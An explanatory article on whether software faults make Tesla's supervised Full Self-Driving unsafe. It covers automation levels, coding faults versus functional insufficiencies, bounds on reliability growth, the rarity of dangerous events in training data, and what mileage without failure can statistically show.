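# Software Faults and Driver Attention in Supervised Full Self-Driving

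## What supervised self-driving is and what would make it unsafe

Supervised self-driving is a form of driver assistance in which a car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on most kinds of road while a person in the driver's seat watches and stays ready to take over. The main example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), usually shortened to FSD (Supervised). Other carmakers sell narrower systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving but only on motorways. By contrast, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

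Whether software bugs make a supervised self-driving car unsafe depends on what the car does, what the human still has to do, what counts as a bug, and how people would otherwise travel.

### An ordinary trip

The driver enters a destination and switches the system on. The car then does nearly everything a passenger would recognise as driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier that argues the company's case to European regulators, lists tasks including changing lanes, merging onto and leaving highways, obeying traffic lights, turning at intersections, going round roundabouts, and giving room to pedestrians and cyclists. In recent versions, the driver can also have the car park at the end of the trip in a lot, on the street, in a driveway or at the curb, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

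On most trips the driver does very little, but they must watch the road, decide whether the place is suitable for using the system, and step in when the car is about to do something wrong. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which approved the system in April 2026, says drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take it back immediately. Sensors in the cabin check that the driver is paying attention. If the driver ignores a series of warnings, the car slows to a stop.

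Those warnings concern the driver's attention, though, not the car's mistakes. If the system fails to detect a red light, the car may run it without warning, so the driver has to notice the error unprompted. Some owners now use the system for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), so driving is now largely a matter of watching for errors for them.

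### What the automation levels mean

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, which the standards body SAE International defines in a document called J3016. FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, and so is BlueCruise. At Level 2 the car controls steering and speed together, while the driver supervises constantly and remains responsible for noticing and responding to whatever happens on the road. At Level 4 the system does all of the driving within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city in tolerable weather, and it must also bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. No human has to be ready. (Level 3 lies between the two: the person may look away but must take over when the car asks.)

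Under J3016, a feature's level "expresses the design intention for the feature", in a passage that Tesla quotes. A neighbouring passage states that the levels do not rank systems by merit or sophistication, so Level 4 does not mean twice as good as Level 2. Tesla has an interest in stressing this, since it allows the company to advertise a very capable car and still leave responsibility with the driver, but its reading of J3016 is correct. A car that could cross a continent without help would still be Level 2 if its maker required somebody to watch it.

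Tesla's taxi service shows that the level of automation can depend on more than how well the software drives. In Austin, the company runs taxis with no one supervising from the driver's seat, but in the San Francisco Bay Area it uses FSD (Supervised) with a safety driver in every car. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, attributes the difference to California's rules, which require a company that goes beyond Level 2 to hand over data that Tesla does not want to release.

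For someone judging safety, then, the level settles who has to catch a failure. It gives no information about how often failures come.

### How Tesla's system works

Eight cameras give the car a view in every direction. A computer in the car uses their images, along with satellite positioning and motion sensors, to work out a path and a speed. The core of the software is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numerical values rather than rules written by a programmer. Tesla trains the network on clips of driving, including emergencies that most people never face, by adjusting those values until the output resembles the examples. The aim is for the network to imitate good human drivers.

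So the program need not contain a line telling the car to stop at a red light. The car stops because drivers in the training clips did. Tesla tells European regulators that this makes the system incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". It also means that an engineer cannot tell from the code what the car will do at a given junction, and has to find out largely by testing.

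The software changes often, through updates that the car downloads over the air. The latest version was 14.3.7 in late August 2026. By early December it was 15.0.3, according to *Tesla FSD 15.0.3 Release Notes* (Reed, 2026), which adds that Tesla's release notes had not changed since 15.0.2, so owners could not learn from them what Tesla had altered between those two versions.

Different cars also run different software on the same day. Cars with Tesla's older AI3 computer get "v14 lite", a reduced version in which Tesla has compressed the behaviour of the software for the newer AI4 computer. European cars run different software from American ones, and RDW warns that the two versions are not comparable. A claim such as "FSD is safe" or "FSD runs red lights" must therefore specify a version and a place before anyone can check it.

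The product's name also varies. Tesla called it Full Self-Driving Beta until 2024, when it replaced "Beta" with "(Supervised)". In October 2026, Tesla renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe but kept the old name in the United States (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Germany's transport ministry had considered "Full Self-Driving" misleading (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). The ministry's concern was reasonable, because a buyer who takes the name literally will expect a Level 4 car.

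Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving had 1.74 million active paying users at the end of September 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the company's quarterly results. That figure covers monthly subscribers and people who paid once, but not free trials. It equals roughly one user for every six cars Tesla has ever delivered, and the share is rising quickly, since more than three quarters of the new cars delivered to North American customers that quarter had the system. Europe, where nine EU countries had allowed the system by then, had just over 100,000 users.

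### Three products that people confuse

Autopilot is Tesla's older and simpler system. It holds a speed, keeps a distance from the car ahead and steers within the lane, mostly on highways. It does not drive the car across town to an address. Like FSD (Supervised), it is a Level 2 system, and many cars on the road have it.

News reports often don't distinguish Autopilot from FSD (Supervised), sometimes because they lack the information to do so. When a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man in another vehicle, the company's data showed that driver assistance was on, but Tesla had redacted the data. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, could not tell which of the two it was. Such a crash is evidence about Tesla's driver assistance in general, but it can't be counted for or against FSD (Supervised) until someone establishes which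 system was driving.

Tesla's own taxi service, Robotaxi, was offering unsupervised rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa by the summer of 2026, and those rides fit the definition of Level 4. The service areas mostly cover small parts of each city, and the cars keep to low-speed routes and largely avoid highways. By the end of September they had driven nearly 2 million miles unsupervised. Customers' cars with the newer computer drove almost a thousand times as far under supervision in 2025 alone. The software's task was also different in those cars, because a human was there to correct its mistakes.

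As of early December 2026, Tesla offers private owners no unsupervised mode. The company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October that one would come in the second quarter of 2027. As Lambert explains, owners would lend their cars to the Robotaxi fleet, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where that service already runs. Elon Musk has been promising buyers something broader since 2016, so the new date deserves some caution.

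### Bugs, limits and misuse

A supervised car can get into trouble in ways that look identical from the pavement and have quite different causes.

One cause is a coding fault, a defect in the software. For example, a programmer writing the routine that interprets speed limits might forget to handle the change from miles to kilometres when a car crosses from Maine into New Brunswick. The car would then read a limit of 100 km/h (62 mph) as 100 mph. The fault would be present from the day of the update but have no effect until the car crossed the border.

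In a functional insufficiency, the software runs exactly as its designers intended, but the design is not good enough for the situation. For example, low sun shining into the cameras may wash out a red light, or a lorry may carry a load of traffic signs unlike anything in the training clips. There is no slip that an engineer could quickly find and correct. The remedy is more training, better cameras, or keeping the car away from such conditions, and none of these guarantees that the problem is gone for good.

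Misuse, where the driver fails to do their part, can also make the system unsafe. RDW's example is reading a newspaper at the wheel. The software may be working flawlessly, but the car has lost the supervision its design relies on.

Safety engineers keep these causes apart, and the car industry has one international standard for malfunctions (ISO 26262) and another for insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse (ISO 21448). People usually say "bug" to mean a coding fault, but in practice they apply the word to any bad move by the car, because the move is all they can see. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes a car on version 14.3.7 that failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train, according to its driver. The network may have failed to recognise the signals, which would be an insufficiency, or it may have recognised them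 and a defect elsewhere in the software lost the result. The driver's account isn't enough to tell which happened. Because this system relies so heavily on a neural network, many of the problems owners call bugs are probably insufficiencies, with ordinary coding faults concentrated in the conventional software around the network.

The distinction affects the remedy, but it matters less to the driver, since a car heading for a train is equally dangerous either way. For the driver, the important question is whether the event is a dangerous failure, meaning one in which the car would crash if nobody intervened.

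### From "has bugs" to "is unsafe"

Risk, in the sense that engineers use, is the frequency of a harm multiplied by its severity. For a car with many possible failures one adds up the products:

risk per mile = (frequency₁ × severity₁) + (frequency₂ × severity₂) + …

Some invented numbers show why this differs from counting bugs. Suppose a car brakes for no reason once every 1,000 miles, and one time in 10,000 the car behind bumps into it and does $5,000 of damage. That fault costs $5,000 every 10 million miles, or a twentieth of a cent per mile. Suppose the car also has a fault that kills someone once every 100 million miles, with each death counted as a $10 million loss. That fault costs ten cents per mile. It occurs 100,000 times less often than the first but contributes 200 times as much risk. An owner who complains about the first fault every month or so will almost certainly never encounter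 the second.

Supervision adds another factor, because a dangerous failure harms someone only when the driver misses it:

crashes per mile = dangerous failures per mile × share that the driver fails to catch

Better software does not make a trip safer if the driver relaxes enough to cancel the improvement. If a car fails dangerously once in 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99 out of 100 failures, it will crash once per million miles. If an update reduces failures to one in 50,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 95 out of 100, the car will still crash once per million miles.

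Practically any large program has bugs, so knowing that a self-driving system has them does not show how often they matter, how serious their effects are, or whether anyone catches them in time. Whether the system is unsafe depends on the overall risk. Hundreds of coding faults do not necessarily make a car unsafe, and inadequate cameras or a sleeping driver can make it unsafe even if the software has no faults.

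The total risk also has to be compared with something, since no way of driving has zero risk. An owner deciding whether to switch the system on should compare it with driving the same car by hand on the same road. A sober, careful, middle-aged commuter is already much safer than most drivers, and the system has to be safer still. For a government, the average driver may be a better comparison. That average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in twenty-year-old cars, so a system could improve on it and still make the careful commuter less safe. A third comparison, with a driverless car, is useful to anyone who could take a robotaxi for the same trip, or who wonders whether a human supervisor adds safety or merely shifts the blame. It is only fair on roads where both kinds of car operate.

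The choice of comparison group can change the result substantially. On main roads below highway class, Tesla reports 69% fewer major collisions with FSD (Supervised) than in hand-driven Teslas that have automatic emergency braking and similar aids, and 90% fewer than in older Teslas that lack them. Both comparisons use the same FSD (Supervised) cars.

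## Why software faults survive years of good driving

A fault like the one that misreads Canadian speed limits can remain in a car for years because it does harm only when several conditions are met at once. The owner has to cross the border with the system on, and the road beyond has to be open and free enough of slower traffic for the car to speed up. If any condition is missing, the car drives exactly as it would without the fault, so the trip doesn't reveal it.

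Engineers describe a fault as a small region in the enormous space of inputs that the cameras and other sensors could deliver. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) treats a fault's failure rate as the chance, per unit of use, that the software receives an input from that region. The rate therefore depends on the driver as well as the fault. The border fault has a rate of zero for a commuter in Ohio, but someone who lives in Maine and works in New Brunswick might encounter it on the first morning.

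Repeating the same drive reveals fewer software faults than one would hope. Littlewood (2005) explains in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems* that if software fails in certain circumstances, it will always fail in them, and the uncertainty lies in when those circumstances arise. A driver who has done the same commute 500 times has mostly tested the same inputs 500 times. Even after a failure, engineers may struggle to reproduce it. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, this often happens when the failure depends on conditions that are hard to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer were doing.

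Suppose a fault occurs once every 100 million miles. An owner who drives 10,000 miles a year would wait 10,000 years for it, on average, and has about one chance in a thousand of encountering it in a decade. But Tesla owners drove a billion miles with FSD (Supervised) in the first 50 days of 2026, according to Teslarati (2026), a trade site. At that pace, the same fault would occur somewhere in the fleet about every five days. Thousands of owners can therefore truthfully report years without trouble while incidents continue across the fleet.

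### Adams's 5,000-year faults

The classic evidence on rare faults comes from mainframe computers. In a 1984 study in IBM's research journal, Edward Adams asked whether customers should install IBM's software fixes in advance or wait until a fault caused them trouble. Installing a fix took work, and the fix could contain an error of its own, so the answer depended on how often each fault would otherwise cause a failure.

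*Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) recounts that Adams used the design errors customers had reported from 1975 through 1980. He modelled each fault as causing failures at random, at its own rate per unit of running time. He could do this because IBM charged by machine usage and so knew how long the software had run. *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, calls the data set tiny but one of the few public ones that include usage. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints the results for nine major products, and the averages are as follows.

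| Average running time between failures from one such fault | Share of all faults | Share of the failures users met |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

Nobody ran a computer for 5,000 years, of course. Thousands of machines ran for a year or so each, and a fault in the top row surfaced on one of them. The pattern hardly varied between products: the rarest class held between 31% and 34% of the faults in every one. (Littlewood puts "more than 60%" of the faults in the 5,000-year class, but the table supports that figure only with the 1,580-year class added.)

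The table also shows why fixing faults improves reliability quickly at first and then slowly. If IBM had fixed the 9% of faults in the bottom four rows, it would have removed 85% of the failures and made the product more than six times as reliable. The next fivefold improvement would have taken three times as many repairs, all to faults that almost no one had seen.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit came from removing a few high-rate faults early, and that typical users of mature software did better to wait for a problem and fix it then. That was sensible advice for mainframes, but it doesn't carry over to cars, where a rare failure may kill somebody. Cobb and Mills calculated from the table that testing software the way people use it raises the time between failures 21 times as effectively as trying to cover every path through the program. Their rule has the same problem, because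 it assumes that all failures are equally serious. Ordinary driving tests software this way, so it helps remove the faults that annoy owners every week but is poor at exposing the rare ones in the table's top rows.

A program with thousands of faults can still work well when each one rarely causes a failure. Littlewood cites an estimate that, around 2005, software in cars caused no more than five deaths a year in Britain. At that time, the software controlled engines and brakes but did not choose where the car went.

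### A ceiling on the failures that remain

Bishop and Bloomfield found an upper limit on how often the remaining faults can cause failures. It depends only on the number of faults at the start, N, and the amount of use since then, T, which for a car can be the distance driven. They assume that the pattern of use stays the same, that removing one fault does not change how often the others cause failures, and that engineers fix each fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure.

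Take one fault that causes λ failures per mile on average. The chance that it has stayed silent for T miles, and is therefore still in the software, is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. If it is still there, it goes on causing failures at the rate λ. Its expected contribution to future failures is the product of the two:

expected contribution = λ × e^(−λT)

When λ is large, the exponential factor is tiny, because somebody will almost certainly have met the fault and fixed it. When λ is small, the fault may well be there but seldom matters. The product peaks in between. Its derivative with respect to λ is e^(−λT) × (1 − λT), which equals zero when λ = 1/T. The worst fault to have, then, is one that should have appeared about once in the distance driven so far. Substituting 1/T for λ gives a contribution of 1/(eT), and no fault can exceed that, whatever its rate. Adding up N faults gives the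 bound:

expected failure rate after T miles ≤ N / (eT)

With 100 faults and a billion miles, the worst case is 100 / (2.718 × 1,000,000,000), or about one failure per 27 million miles. This happens when each fault causes a failure once per billion miles on average. About 37 of the faults would remain after the billion miles, and together they would cause a failure every 27 million miles. The same software would have failed once every 10 million miles at the start, so a billion miles of driving and perfect repair would have made it less than three times as reliable.

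A hundred faults is a reasonable guess for the conventional part of the software. According to Ladkin, good practice leaves a little under one defect per thousand lines of code, and the best documented projects leave about one per 25,000. At those rates, 100 faults would be expected in roughly 100,000 lines of good code or 2.5 million lines of code from the best projects, although only some of them would be dangerous.

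Real software usually does better than the bound because its faults do not all occur at the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is too pessimistic by a factor of 4.2, which would raise 27 million miles to about 115 million. They later derived a less pessimistic limit from a more realistic spread of rates in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*.

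They also checked the original bound against real records and found exceptions. Software for telephone exchanges sometimes ran more than ten times longer between failures than the bound required, then got worse again after long use, apparently because the maker had installed it at new sites with different settings. In a laboratory experiment with 31 known faults, the result for one fault, which a correction had introduced, fell far below the predicted line.

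Tesla changes how its driving software is used whenever it launches it in a new country or adds a manoeuvre, which breaks the assumption of a constant pattern of use. Bishop and Bloomfield treat a new mode of use as a program with no mileage, so the bound on failures jumps up and then falls again. Billions of American miles are therefore weak evidence of how the software will perform in its first month on Dutch roads. European cars also run different software, which weakens the evidence further.

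Engineers may also need more than one failure to identify a fault. If they need d failures per fault, the bound becomes Nd/(eT). With d = 10, the bound in the example rises to one failure per 2.7 million miles. Supervision makes diagnosis harder because when a driver brakes before the car does, nobody knows for certain whether the car was about to fail.

The exposure of a fault introduced by an update counts only from the day of that update. Bishop and Bloomfield show that this hardly matters in the long run, provided the software stays unchanged for long enough. Tesla went from version 14.3.7 to 15.0.3 in a little over three months. At the pace of early 2026, the whole fleet would drive about 2 billion miles in that time, so if a retrained network counts as new software, T never gets much larger than that. This reading is pessimistic, because a new network keeps most of the old one's behaviour,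 but no one can tell how much from its numerical values.

The number of faults, N, is no easier to estimate. The number of bugs a company has already found is a poor guide. Fenton and Neil (1999) report in *Software metrics* that, in two releases of a large commercial system, almost all the faults found in testing before release were in modules that then ran nearly without trouble, perhaps because testers had examined those modules properly. For a neural network, it is unclear what to count. Bishop and Bloomfield mention an extreme case in which a program has infinitely many faults, each infinitely small, so fixing them one at a time leaves the failure rate unchanged.

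### What changes when a neural network drives

A learned driving system is not as bad as that extreme case, since training on one awkward junction usually improves the car's behaviour at similar ones. A programmer can fix the border fault by adding one line that converts the units. To fix a network that mishandles a kind of railway crossing, however, engineers have to add clips of crossings to the training set and adjust the network's values again. Those values also determine how the car treats roundabouts and cyclists, so repairing one behaviour can disturb another.

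Success in one scene also doesn't guarantee success in the next. The network calculates a path from the values of millions of pixels, and a wet road or a lower sun can change that path even though a person would see the same junction. Tools such as DeepTest and DeepRoad test for this weakness by altering driving scenes and checking whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

The deeper difficulty is a shortage of examples of how to avoid a crash. Liu and Feng (2022) named this problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. In training, a computer calculates how the network's values should change for each example in a batch, then averages the results. If only one example in a million contains anything about avoiding a crash, 99.9% of batches of 1,000 will contain no such example, and their averages will carry no information about avoiding crashes.

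Liu and Feng prove a version of this. Under a simplifying assumption, the variance of that average is at least 1/ρ times as large when the network learns from all the data as when it learns only from the rare events, where ρ is the share of rare events. If that share is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large. Their first remedy is therefore training on the rare events. These need to include near misses in which the car avoided a crash, as well as crashes, because otherwise the network has no example of the right response.

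In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a related task, predicting how likely a dangerous event is within the next moment. Existing methods tended either to raise too many alarms or to miss real danger. Their method trains in stages, increasing the share of dangerous moments in the data as training proceeds. Tesla's training clips of emergencies serve the same purpose. By choosing its clips, a company can partly overcome the rarity of dangerous events, but it can only choose from events that somebody has recorded or thought to simulate.

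### Why an update can add faults

Engineers fix a weak network by training it further and releasing an update, but an update can undo earlier gains. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies one way this happens. In an end-to-end driving system, one part of the network turns camera images into a long list of numbers that describes the scene, and another part turns those numbers into driving. If engineers retrain only the first part, it may represent the scene more accurately but arrange its numbers differently, and the unchanged second part will misread them. Starting the training from different random values can be enough to cause this mismatch.

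Li and colleagues repaired the mismatch with a small translating layer between the two parts. In their hardest test, they switched between a perception model trained on real driving data and one trained in a simulator, and the translated system kept over 91% of its original driving score. Fitting the layer took 0.91 hours, compared with 22.18 hours for the alternative. The repair is quick and useful, but the average score doesn't show which situations got worse, and the system could fail completely in a rare one with little effect on the average.

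Roth's 2026 blog post, *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, gives an example from Tesla's cars, based on a website where owners log their drives. Roth found that most of version 14's apparent decline after its first release, which many people believed was real, came from an unusually good early figure based on very few drives. The one setback that looked real was in version 14.3.2, when false braking and navigation errors returned for both experienced and new testers. Version 14.3.3 began to recover. The rate at which drivers took over for critical reasons did not change.

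Roth attributes the setback to Tesla's rewrite of the compiler, the program that translates the network into instructions for the car's computer. If Roth is right, the fault was in conventional software, and an update can make the car drive worse even when the network hasn't been retrained. The evidence is thin because the testers are volunteers and the explanation rests on timing and owners' reports. But the explanation fits earlier experience with software. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most of the failures in his nine products to attempts to fix other failures. That claim is second-hand and the share is surprisingly high, so it is safer to rely on Adams's milder point that fixes sometimes introduce new errors.

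### Fleets, simulation and emergency braking

Defenders of the system can reasonably reply that no earlier software had a fleet of cars to learn from. Tesla's owners drove about 6 million miles with the system in 2021 and 4.25 billion in 2025, according to Teslarati. A large fleet helps Tesla in the way thousands of customers helped IBM, because the company sees every week a kind of event that no single owner would see in a lifetime. Tesla can then collect the clips, retrain the software and send the update to every car, including the great majority that never encountered the problem.

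Training on clips from the fleet works best for failures that cause an obvious event, such as a crash, hard braking or the driver grabbing the wheel. If a car rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction and the driver doesn't react, there may be nothing to prompt anyone to look at the clip. A failure also has to happen with someone in the car before there is a clip to train on. Some failures are too rare even for a large fleet. At 20 million miles a day, an event that occurs once per 10 billion miles comes up less than once a year, which is a poor basis for training.

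Elon Musk has said that roughly 10 billion miles may be needed for safe unsupervised driving at scale, because of the "long tail" of rare situations. At the pace of early 2026, the fleet would have reached that total in the spring, but private owners still had no unsupervised mode in December. There is no reason to expect the software to become safe suddenly at a particular mileage. By Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, driving ten times as far cuts the upper bound on the failure rate to a tenth, and whether that is low enough depends on N, the unknown number of faults.

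Simulation could fill the gap by producing rare events on demand. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) observes that nobody can prove a driving system correct, because nobody can define "correct". For example, a car might rightly run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind it. The paper therefore proposes estimating the probability that a measure of safety falls below a chosen threshold in normal traffic. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Liu and Feng warn that errors in modelling other road users make simulations differ from reality, and that most existing methods could handle only short scenes with a few vehicles.

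A more modest use of simulation is to create variations of a failure that has already occurred, so that engineers can check after each update whether it has returned. This is called regression testing. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Bug2Scenario*, show why it is difficult. They took simulated failures of Autoware, an open-source driving system, and asked language models to write variations. In one original failure, the car hit another road user whose position conflicted with its route. A variation written from only the label "collision" made the car run a red light, which is a different failure from the one being tested.

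Cao and colleagues therefore had the language model first describe the cause, then vary the weather, the route or the other road users while keeping that cause in place. Compared with plain prompting, their method raised the share of variations that clearly preserved the original cause by 6.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.104). When they also counted borderline cases, the gain was 10.6 points and statistically significant. People still had to review the results. Finding the cause is likely to be harder in an end-to-end network than in Autoware, which consists of separate modules whose output engineers can inspect.

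The simulator may need testing too. Some simulators are now neural networks, known as world models, that generate what the cameras would see next. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) applies regression testing to these models and to the software that tests them. If a car's score changes after an update to a learned simulator, the cause may be the car or the simulator.

Staged tests on real roads avoid that problem, but they can still miss rare faults. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in over 230,000 tests in six European cities, where each test was an encounter with a road feature such as a traffic light or a crosswalk. At roundabouts, the car passed 98.9% of 6,974 tests and failed about 77, none of which Tesla considered safety-critical. These results are decent evidence about ordinary city driving but weak evidence about how the car handles surprises, because Tesla chose the routes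 and road features in advance.

The remaining remedy is to keep surviving faults from causing a crash. Automatic emergency braking, for example, is a separate function that brakes when a collision is imminent, regardless of what the driving software is doing. Suppose the driving software fails dangerously once per 100,000 miles and emergency braking misses one such failure in ten. If the misses are unrelated to the original failures, the car crashes once per million miles, which makes it ten times safer than it would be without emergency braking. But if half of the failures come from something that defeats both functions, such as low sun shining into cameras they share, the car crashes about once per 180,000 miles and is only about 1.8 times safer.

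Such overlap is common even when engineers try to avoid it. The 31 faults in Bishop and Bloomfield's laboratory experiment came from three programs that were designed differently to avoid shared faults, yet some of the faults occurred in more than one program. Emergency braking is also limited, because it can help when something is in front of the car but not when the car runs a red light and another vehicle hits it from the side.

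Tesla's published figures do not show how much emergency braking contributes to preventing crashes. With FSD (Supervised) on, it activates 74% to 84% less often than in hand-driven Teslas with the same safety features. The system may get into fewer dangerous situations, drivers may take over before emergency braking is needed, or emergency braking may miss some of the same objects as the driving network. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a count of crashes prevented, but Tesla counts activations.

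The driver is the layer that shares least with the software. Drivers see with their own eyes, so they can be right when glare blinds every camera. Tesla relies on this when it argues to regulators that safety does not require the car to drive flawlessly.

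## How much a record of miles without failure can show

An owner who has driven for two years without a dangerous failure has evidence about the car, but mostly about its common failures. If the car fails dangerously once per 100,000 miles on average, an owner who has covered 24,000 miles with the system on would expect 0.24 failures. If failures come at random at a steady rate, the chance of having none is e^(−0.24), or about 79%. About 7,900 of 10,000 such owners would therefore report no trouble, although their cars would be as dangerous as those of the other 2,100.

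To have a 95% chance of seeing even one such failure, the owner would have to drive about 300,000 miles, which takes 25 years at 12,000 miles a year.

A record without failures is also weak evidence of how long it will last. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate. After a period t₀ without failure, that observer should put the chance of a further period t without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when the two periods are equal, so by this reasoning, after 24,000 miles without failure, the observer should put the chance of another 24,000 without failure at 50%.

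### The rule of three

The same exponential gives a limit on the failure rate. If events occur λ times per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). Suppose we call a rate implausible when it would leave less than a 5% chance of a record this clean. The borderline rate then satisfies:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so λ ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper limit on an event's rate is about 3/n after n miles without the event. For the owner with 24,000 miles and no dangerous failure, the limit is one such failure per 8,000 miles. The car may fail far less often than that, but the owner's record can't rule out a rate that high.

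The 95% means that if the true failure rate were at or above the limit, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure in that many miles. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe about the rate before the driving started.

### 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands

In mid-June 2026, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km (14.9 million miles) with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate is about one relevant incident per 8 million km (5 million miles).

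The 24 million km in the Dutch record is short compared with the average distance between road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or one per 148 million km. The Dutch record is therefore compatible with a death rate up to 18 times the American one. Ordinary drivers at the American rate would have had an 85% chance of covering 24 million km without a death. Using a more recent rate, or the Dutch one, would change these figures, but 24 million km would still be shorter than the average distance between deaths.

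The strength of this evidence depends on what "relevant" means, which RDW does not define. At American rates for 2013, 14.9 million miles of driving would produce about 0.16 deaths and 11 reported injuries. A count of zero would therefore be strong evidence that these cars and drivers did better than average if the word covers every injury, but it shows almost nothing if the word covers only deaths. Reuters' *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software* (2026) worded the phrase as "serious incidents", which is narrower than "any injury" but no more exact than "relevant".

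The word does not seem to cover every collision. Tesla counted three in the Netherlands over 23.6 million km up to 5 June, according to EVWire (2026), an electric-car news site. All three happened off the highways, where the cars drove 7.0 million of those km. RDW may have judged them minor or not caused by the system. Three events are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the 95% range for non-highway driving runs from one collision per 0.8 million km to one per 11 million km. Tesla claims 3.5 times fewer collisions than in manual driving, but with that range the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 17 times fewer, even if the two kinds of driving were otherwise alike.

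The Dutch record also reflects the car and the driver together. If drivers catch 99 out of 100 dangerous failures, one incident per 8 million km corresponds to one dangerous failure per 80,000 km (50,000 miles), so the record cannot rule out that the car would crash that often without supervision. Tesla's tests before approval have the same limitation. Its engineers supervised 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that the company attributed to the system, but they knew the car's weaknesses better than a customer would.

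### Why testing cannot reach the highest standards

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before carmakers did. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a typical requirement for flight computers, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so observing a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years when testing one computer, or 114 years when testing 10,000.

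Fixing faults during the test is not enough to support the claim. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as six bugs were removed. If that trend continued, meeting the flight requirement would mean removing 23 bugs, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. At its 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and at the 130th it was 70 times as long.

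At an average of 25 mph, the American traffic death rate in 2013 works out to one death per 3.7 million hours. As a safety standard for cars, this is about 2,700 times less demanding than the flight requirement. A large fleet can therefore test whether its cars match an average human driver, although usually only after they have gone on sale.

### The 2016 mileage estimates, ten years later

The best-known calculation for cars comes from *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND, an American policy institute. They worked out how many miles a self-driving fleet would need to drive to support different claims with 95% confidence.

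| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers* | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*With an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

The 275 million miles come from applying the rule of three to the 2013 death rate. The 8.8 billion miles are how far cars would have to drive, at the human rate, for 96 deaths to occur. That many deaths are needed because the relative uncertainty in a count of x events is about 1.96/√x at 95% confidence, which falls to 20% when x is 96. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would need 12.5 years to support the easiest claim about deaths and about 500 years to support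 the hardest. At the time, Google's whole fleet had driven 1.3 million miles.

Those waiting times no longer apply. Tesla owners had driven more than 8.2 billion supervised miles by February 2026, according to The Driven's *Tesla cars with FSD Supervised have officially driven 13 billion kilometres* (2026). At that winter's pace, the fleet covers 275 million miles in two weeks and would have passed a total of 11 billion in July.

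Derek Jones, a software researcher, made this objection on a mailing list of safety engineers in December 2025. He called the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock had instead asked how to show that a vehicle is safe enough before allowing its mass use. Aviation regulators can see afterwards that most types of airliner had few accidents, but when they certify a new type, they have to decide whether it will be one of the exceptions.

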